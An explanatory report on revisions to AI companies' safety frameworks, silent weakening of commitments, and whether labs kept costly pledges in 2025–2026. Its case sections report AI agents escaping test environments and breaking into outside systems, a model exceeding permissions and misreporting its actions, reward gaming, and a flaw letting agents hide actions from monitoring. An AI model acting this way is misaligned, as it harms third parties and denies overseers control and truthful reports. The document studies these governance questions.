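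All sixteen companies joined an information-sharing forum, but only two gave the government non-public information. This difference looks political, because joining a forum is easy while giving the government such information may expose a company to scrutiny. Red-teaming was closer to experimental, so results were mixed. Seven companies earned the point for internal testing and eight for external testing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk. The two broadest commitments, on societal risks and on society's greatest challenges, are so vague that their scores depend heavily on the criteria the researchers wrote. Anthropic scored zero on society's greatest challenges despite coming second overall, which probably reflects its priorities more than its reliability.

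The frameworks mostly leave the final decision on halting development to executives. Under Anthropic's, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under OpenAI's, the company's leadership is responsible for accepting any remaining risk, though the board can reverse its decision. A score for the text therefore can't show whether a company would halt, because the same text could lead to a halt under one chief executive and a launch under the next, as symbolic implementation would predict.

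## How safety frameworks changed after publication

A score applies to one version of a safety framework, and companies rewrite their frameworks often. Anthropic published nine numbered versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. SaferAI's researchers compared versions for only two companies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared versions for all seven companies that had revised a framework and checked how much of the change each company had disclosed.

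Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, including those that appear only in the later version. Zhu then checked whether each change appeared in the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement.

### How the silent revision rate works

A commitment here is any statement that the company will do something, whether the wording is as firm as "must" or as loose as "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. In April 2026, for example, Meta materially changed what follows from a test result when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model. New wording of the same force would not count as a material change.

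Zhu sorts material changes into three groups. A change is announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account covers the subject but not the direction or substance. For example, Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months, but it described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". A change is silent if the account doesn't identify it.

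The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose the fictional company Tarn AI makes ten material changes to its framework. Its changelog describes four clearly, gives only the subject of three ("updated our incident reporting"), and leaves out three. The strict rate, which counts both the vague and the omitted changes, is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60 percent, and the lenient rate, which counts only the omitted ones, is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent.

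These figures depend on how finely a reader divides the text. If one of the omitted changes affected a sentence about biological, chemical and cyber tests, a reader could count it as three changes. Tarn would then have made twelve changes, and its rates would be 67 and 42 percent.

### What companies disclosed

Companies had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is therefore 30 percent, and the strict rate, which also counts partly announced changes, is 64 percent. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the lenient rate fell to 20 percent and the strict rate to 49 percent.

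| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
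| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

The differences between companies are less certain than they look. Microsoft's strict rate is based on only 21 changes, and its 95 percent confidence interval is 65 to 95 percent. The gap between Google DeepMind's two revisions is larger than the gap between Anthropic's average and Microsoft's.

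The overall rates also leave out the least and the most transparent revisions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. If all 88 of its changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise to 71 percent and the overall lenient rate to 43 percent. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu excluded those five revisions but traced one of them in full. Its redline showed all five material changes, but the two written summaries that Anthropic published with it did not identify two of the five on the strict reading.

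Zhu suggests that companies disclose more when they list changes as separate items. Across the eight pairs, the rank correlation between the number of items and the strict rate is −0.58, which could be due to chance with so few pairs. The correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. OpenAI and Microsoft each published one item for every 3.5 changes, but their strict rates are 57 and 86 percent.

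Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version number. Most replacements only fixed errors or formatting, but in March 2025 Meta changed the scope of its framework to exclude models that merely match the most capable existing ones.

### More weakening than strengthening

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under Zhu's rules, a change that partly strengthens and partly weakens a commitment counts as a weakening. Excluding these 54 mixed changes lowers the share to 70 percent.

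Companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. With these additions included, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. These counts don't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, or by how much, since a company could replace one firm promise with three vague ones.

Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings, but the difference is of a particular kind.

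| How the company disclosed the change | Weakened (187 changes) | Strengthened (54 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30% | 48% |
| Partly announced | 37% | 22% |
| Silent | 33% | 30% |
| Strict silent revision rate | 70% | 52% |

Companies left strengthened and weakened commitments out of their announcements about equally often. When they weakened a commitment, though, they were more likely to mention the subject without making the direction of the change clear. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability when one of them had lost its numerical example. The gap between 70 and 52 percent is in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, but some of these comparisons are based on very few commitments, since OpenAI strengthened only two and Anthropic's version 3.0 only four.

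### How far to trust coding by AI models

Claude Fable 5.1, an AI model made by Anthropic, did most of the coding, including a first pass over all 710 commitments. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Zhu ran the same model three more times without showing it the earlier answers. For 249 commitments, at least one run differed from the existing code, so Zhu re-examined all of these, had the model code them again blind, and settled the remaining disputes.

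Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material and 0.92 on what had happened to the commitment. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

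Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, the distinction that determines the strict rate, but they had little effect on the overall strict rate. In the sample, the two models' strict rates were 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent under Zhu's codes. The lenient rate looks less secure. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate only moved from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient rate's confidence interval of 26 to 35 percent doesn't reflect how much it depends on these judgements.

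Zhu wrote the coding rules, settled disputes and had a hypothesis about the result, and no other person coded the changes independently. The other coders were all Claude models following Zhu's rules, so they could all have made the same mistakes. Revisions by Anthropic, which develops Claude, also account for 42 percent of the 392 changes. Anthropic's strict rates are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign that its models favoured it, but human coders would provide a much better check, and Zhu has released the materials they would need. Even perfect coding would not show whether 64 percent is unusually high, because nobody has measured the same rate for standards in other industries.

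### Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company has since loosened this promise twice.

The first time was in October 2024, with version 2.0. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classes this as a silent weakening. This is debatable, because the interim measures had to give equal assurance and Anthropic still promised in version 2.2 to pause training if security fell short. But Anthropic's changelog described the update as maintaining its commitment not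 to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and few readers would have guessed that the general pledge to pause had been removed.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the unilateral pledge openly. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now commits to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations. (A model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.)

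| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |

Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. The original pledge would have covered this case, which is probably when a pause would have the biggest downsides. Both promises also depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether either applies.

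In return, the company must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and publicly grade itself on a list of safety goals. If the company justifies going ahead largely by citing the risk from other companies' models, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

The policy's main argument is that a careful developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such unclear evidence was unlikely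 to persuade them. Governments had also moved slowly. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

These are serious reasons, but the main argument depends on the assumptions that rivals wouldn't slow down if Anthropic did and that their safeguards would be worse. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Changing the rule early is more honest than changing it in the week of a launch, but it means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept its original pledge.

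Another weakness of the conditional promise is that, if other companies copy it, weak safeguards across the industry would be stable, because no company would have to strengthen its own first. Strong safeguards would also be stable once every company had them, because each would have to match the rest.

Zhu criticizes how Anthropic disclosed the changes. Anthropic explained the end of the unilateral pledge at length, but it did not identify 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, even by subject. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic lists redlines for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but none for version 3.0, its largest revision. In the new policy, Anthropic also promises to record the differences between versions in its changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and links to the announcement.

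### OpenAI's clause on competitors

Anthropic's change affects whether it will stop. A clause in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) affects how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet these conditions:

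- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's filters have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 70. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 80 if it judged, perhaps correctly, that anyone its weaker filters let through could already use the rival's model. If a second rival then released a model whose filters stopped only 50, OpenAI could lower its requirement again, to 60. The last condition only requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards than the worst developer, so OpenAI's requirement can keep falling if the weakest safeguards in the industry get weaker.

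Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. Whenever OpenAI's internal safety group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when this factor influences an ordinary decision.

OpenAI was fairly open about the clause, listing it in the changelog and describing the conditions in a public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics noticed it at once. The changelog omitted another change. In the earlier version, OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but the new version leaves outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion.

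### Learning, competitive pressure or decoupling

A company may weaken a commitment because it has learned that the commitment was badly designed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given specific and believable explanations of this kind. Anthropic changed the interval between tests of its models from three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule had forced staff to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them. OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model because it had come to consider that method flawed.

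Learning could account for much of the 75 percent. Companies wrote their first frameworks before they knew which details mattered, so they would naturally remove some of them later, and Zhu's method often counts lost detail as weakening. Learning does not explain as easily why a company would be vague about what it had changed.

The best direct evidence is for competitive pressure, because both companies refer to competitors in their texts. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI's revision came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. But a company might make the same change because of competition or because it had learned from experience. OpenAI moved toward automated tests because it was releasing models more often, and these tests could both sensibly improve its process and let it launch sooner.

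The third possibility is decoupling, where the framework is only for show. Zhu thinks the difference in disclosure between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling better than forgetfulness, since people who forgot to list changes would forget both kinds equally. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and notes that the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about what they added. The 70 and 52 percent figures also make the evidence for decoupling look stronger than it is, because companies omitted the two kinds of change about equally often.

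A more basic problem with this reading is that a company that ignores its framework has little reason to weaken it, since it can ignore a strict text just as easily and the strict text looks better. Loosening a promise suggests that somebody at the company expected to have to keep it. But if outsiders start to check, or a law obliges companies to follow what they have published, even a decoupled company would want its text to match what it was already doing.

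Changes within one revision can have different causes. Decoupling is a poor explanation for the end of Anthropic's pause pledge, because the company announced and defended that change, but it can't be ruled out for the changes that Anthropic didn't identify. Most of the evidence needed to tell the causes apart is inside the companies.

| Evidence | Learning | Competitive pressure | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
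| When staff began drafting the change | After a test or incident exposed a fault in the old rule | When a rival's launch was near or their own model approached a threshold | When outsiders began to check compliance |
| What happened to practice afterwards | It changed, and safeguards worked at least as well | It changed, and launches came sooner than the old rule allowed | It stayed the same, because staff had not been following the old rule |
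| What happens if rivals become more careful | The new rule stays | The company restores the old rule | The text may change, but practice doesn't |

Outsiders can compare the dates of a new framework and a launch, but they usually can't see when drafting began or whether the company followed the old rule. A company that revised its framework because of something it learned could make that easier to believe by publishing the results that led to each change and by applying the old rule to any model already in training.

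## What companies did when keeping a pledge was costly

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work that they had wanted to do, and OpenAI withheld a model that it had planned to sell. Critics have also named occasions when a company went ahead although its own promises seemed to require it to wait. Four questions help in comparing these cases:

1. Had the company written the commitment down beforehand?
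2. Did the event that triggers the commitment occur?
3. Did the company cite the commitment when it acted?
4. What did acting cost, or what would it have cost?

A company's conduct can show whether it kept a pledge, but it seldom shows that the pledge caused the conduct, because the company might have done the same thing without it. Even a company that cites its policy may have decided for other reasons and used the policy to justify the decision.

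A company's restraint is the strongest evidence that its pledge matters when the company had no other obvious reason for restraint, and there were few such cases in 2026. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a pledge influences a company. After a serious security failure, the company would be 90 percent likely to stop training if the pledge matters and 80 percent likely if it doesn't. Seeing the company stop should then raise the observer's confidence that the pledge matters to only 53 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.7). If there had been no failure, and the two probabilities were 30 and 5 percent, seeing it stop would raise that confidence to 86 percent.

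### OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

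OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed 25 days later. The company now believed that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the framework's condition for release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September.

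This case fits the four questions best. OpenAI had written the rule down, acted before it was sure that the trigger had occurred, and cited the framework both times. Neither announcement relied on the framework's clause on competitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

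But OpenAI still judged for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. In one of its tests, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, using a different simulation, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both results can be right, since a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another, but they suggest that an outside judge might have decided differently about release.

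The date of the trigger is also open to dispute. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines with other models. If they were right, OpenAI's response in August came late.

### Two pauses in training

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

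The Critical threshold can't explain why this pause began. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates its start to July, before OpenAI reached its finding about Astra. The threshold more plausibly explains why OpenAI then kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI described its new approach as extending beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to a looser promise, writing that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities outran safety. That promise includes no test, so nobody can tell when it applies or whether OpenAI has broken it.

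OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the "great cost and delays" to its research, but it estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a company has a fixed amount of computing power for both, it can do about 17 percent less of that work (1 − 1/1.2). Unlike a pause of some weeks, this reduction lasts as long as the monitoring does.

The next pause came in September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. Mint and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) both link the decision to the research model, and the Straits Times article could draw on OpenAI's fuller account from October. The Los Angeles Times instead linked the decision to other incidents,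 in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. The research model incident happened on 20 September and training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

OpenAI may have broken one of its own rules during this incident. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Under the procedure OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and must otherwise pause the run immediately (Forlini, 2026). If this was a top-priority alert and staff never established that it was false, OpenAI overran its limit by about two hours, 33 days after announcing it. The episode could therefore count both as a costly pause and as a lapse.

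### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and did not accurately report its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

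This is the clearest example of a company giving up a product, but it is weak evidence of a company keeping a pledge. Jain referred to an internal bar for safety and alignment, and the reports mention no published threshold that the model had crossed. OpenAI had written in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but didn't say how much would be enough. An outsider therefore couldn't have predicted from OpenAI's documents that it would hold this model back, or called its release a breach if OpenAI had gone ahead.

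The cost is also hard to estimate. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and it gave up the launch just before its annual developer conference. But it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. An assistant that misreports its own work is a worse product, so OpenAI might have delayed the model for commercial reasons alone.

### Anthropic's halted evaluations and training environments

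In July, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. The company had also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. Most were back in use by the time of the report, but some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

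Anthropic did not cite its Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason, though it lists that policy among the ways it meets its voluntary commitments. By then it had dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Axios reports that in mid-August the company said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. So by its own account, Anthropic was doing more than its written policy required.

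The post also describes restraint before the July discoveries. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after it saw signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use as faulty. That spring, it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

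No public scandal forced these earlier steps, but Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to take them. Faulty environments produce worse models, and any developer wants to protect its model weights. This roughly fits administrative implementation, where a company does what it promised because it wants the result anyway.

### Two alleged lapses

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published one on 16 April, 22 days later. Google told critics that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

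Under the White House commitments, Google pledged to report publicly on each significant new model. Whether it broke that pledge depends on whether an experimental release counts. On Google's reading it doesn't, and the model card was early because it came out before general availability. That reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the commitment, since people were already using the model and a company could call almost any launch experimental. The lapse, if it was one, was short, and keeping the pledge would have delayed the release by at most a few weeks. Google was competing with OpenAI and may have thought even that delay too long.

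The complaint about OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. This was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so its safety framework required safeguards before release (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI left out the required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that this broke both California law and OpenAI's own promise.

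OpenAI disputed this, saying that these safeguards apply only when high cyber risk coincides with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its internal safety group had found no long-range autonomy.

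The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch and couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. It also had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High as a precaution. It didn't take the same precaution on autonomy, where doing so would have required more safeguards. This doesn't prove a breach, because the proxies may have been good ones, but it shows how much a company can gain from interpreting its own rule, especially in the week of a launch meant to win back the lead in AI coding. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

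| Case | Written down beforehand? | Did the trigger occur? | Did the company cite it? | Cost of keeping to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays and restricts GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Yes, in its framework | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | Yes | Delays, and blocked legitimate work |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, from July 2026 | Only as a general promise | No published trigger | Altman cited the general promise | Research delays, then continuing monitoring costs |
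| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | Rule on pausing a single run, but none found for so broad a halt | Serious incident | It cited the need for more safeguards | Up to 11 days of work |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Standard for alignment without a published pass mark | Model failed an internal bar | It cited the internal bar | A planned product |
| Anthropic halts evaluations and training environments, summer 2026 | No specific rule cited | Serious incidents | No | Several weeks of some training |
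| Google publishes the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late, March–April 2025 | Yes, in the White House commitments | Disputed: "experimental" release | It cited its own publication plan | Up to about three weeks' delay |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, in its framework | Disputed: long-range autonomy | Yes, with its own interpretation | More safeguards, and possibly a later launch |

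The first row is the only case in which a company had a specific written rule, agreed that the trigger had occurred, and acted on it. In both alleged lapses, the company had a rule but read it as not applying. Vague wording therefore lets a company get credit for restraint that no rule required and deny that a rule covers what it has done.

### Other reasons for restraint

Security incidents are the best-supported alternative to the pledges as an explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work. Both companies stopped soon after discovering an incident, and both gave the incidents as a reason. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress who has been questioning Anthropic, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's systems has good reason to stop and repair its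 own systems, regardless of what it has pledged.

Legal exposure probably mattered too, though it is harder to connect to particular decisions. In a letter to OpenAI dated 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states make up the coalition behind such demands. The letter can't have caused the July pause, which had already begun, but OpenAI's lawyers could have expected such a letter. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also promoted a bill, introduced that July, that would require companies to be able to shut their models down.

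California's law also makes it harder to interpret what OpenAI did about the Critical threshold. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, but a company can be legally required to follow a rule it published even if no law required it to write that rule.

Customers and investors could give a company reasons to stop or to continue. Business customers want agents that stay within their permissions, and Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Another serious incident could lower the price of those shares, but so could falling behind a rival. Pressure from investors alone is therefore a poor explanation for why a company would stop.

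Many Anthropic employees and some senior leaders signed a letter calling for the industry to coordinate its pace, which is some direct evidence of pressure from staff. It is unknown whether this pressure changed any decision. The April freeze shows that Anthropic was already willing to slow some work down, and the company presented the letter as part of the case for coordination between companies and governments.

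The pledge may have affected how OpenAI showed restraint more than whether it did. The company's framework gave staff a definition to test Astra against and set consequences for the result. Without the framework, OpenAI might still have tightened its security after July, but it would have had less reason to announce that an unreleased model might be extremely dangerous, and to do so one day after reaching that conclusion.

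OpenAI's decisions in February and August offer a rough test of this, since the company seems to have been working under the same framework both times. In February, when there had been no major incident, it chose the reading of the framework that let the launch go ahead. In August, weeks after a major incident, it acted on a threshold before confirming that the model had reached it. This fits political implementation, in which a company complies when somebody can press it to. But Critical is a higher level than High and Astra was a much more capable model, so a company guided only by its framework might also have been more careful in August. Two decisions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

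Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped some training at about the same time, which fits the prediction that competitors halt together or not at all. The incidents are again an obvious common cause. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's or stopped all its work.

### Cases that nobody hears about

Outsiders learn that a company kept a pledge mostly when the company announces it, and that it broke one mostly when a journalist, watchdog or employee notices. Suppose companies face 100 decisions in which keeping a pledge would be costly, and they keep it in 60. If the public hears of 30 percent of the kept pledges and 5 percent of the breaches, it will know of 18 kept pledges and 2 breaches, and companies will seem to keep their word 90 percent of the time. If it instead hears of 5 percent of the kept pledges and 30 percent of the breaches, it will know of 3 kept pledges and 12 breaches,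 and companies will seem to keep their word 20 percent of the time.

Anthropic's earlier restraint is an example of compliance that almost went unreported. The company described the February rollback and the April freeze in its 31 August post, when it was under pressure to show that it took safety seriously. Other companies may have done similar things and never had a reason to mention them.

Breaches can stay hidden for longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of this only in August 2026, from the company's risk report. If Anthropic had not published such reports, the gap might never have become known.

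Companies are sometimes unaware of their own incidents too. The earliest of Anthropic's security incidents took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI, which has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The safety research groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

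The sample is also narrow. All seven cases in the table come from three American companies that publish detailed frameworks and reports, which makes their lapses easier to detect. Outsiders can't accuse a signatory such as Mistral of ignoring a written threshold, because it has published no framework. A list of known lapses will therefore tend to make the most open companies look worst.

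## How auditing and law change the effect of a pledge

The public seldom learns whether a company kept a costly pledge, because the company holds the records and nobody else has a right to see them. A law or an auditor can add up to four things to a pledge: precise duties, disclosure, an outside check, and a penalty. Existing arrangements combine these very differently.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
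|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise duties | Few | Four controls, which each company designs | Detailed steps for assessing and limiting risk | A list of subjects that a framework must cover |
| Disclosure | Framework and public reports, with exceptions | None in the four controls | Full documents to a regulator, with summaries for the public where needed | Framework, a report with each new model, and reasons for changes |
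| Outside checking | Optional | An auditor that the company chooses | Outside evaluators in most cases, plus the regulator | No compulsory audit |
| Penalty | None | None announced | Fines under the EU's AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable models. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way.

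The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter requires a company to give the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each covered model. The company must normally bring in independent evaluators and must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. It must also record how and why it changed its framework, a duty aimed at silent revisions.

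Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A company that signs the code gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the law. The Commission focuses on whether the company follows the code, and can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, and can expect more requests for information.

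The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Four months is too short to judge how readily the Commission will use this power.

Meta signed the Seoul commitments and published its framework on time, but it refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. This suggests that some companies sign a pledge partly because nobody can enforce it, though Meta may have objected more to the code's other chapters than to the one on safety. xAI's choice is easier to interpret because it signed only the safety chapter.

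### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties cover developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They still choose their own thresholds, but failing to follow their framework now violates state law.

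The framework must describe the company's approach to subjects including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. The Midas Project relied on this law in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which meant it could take the complaint to an official as well as cite a promise.

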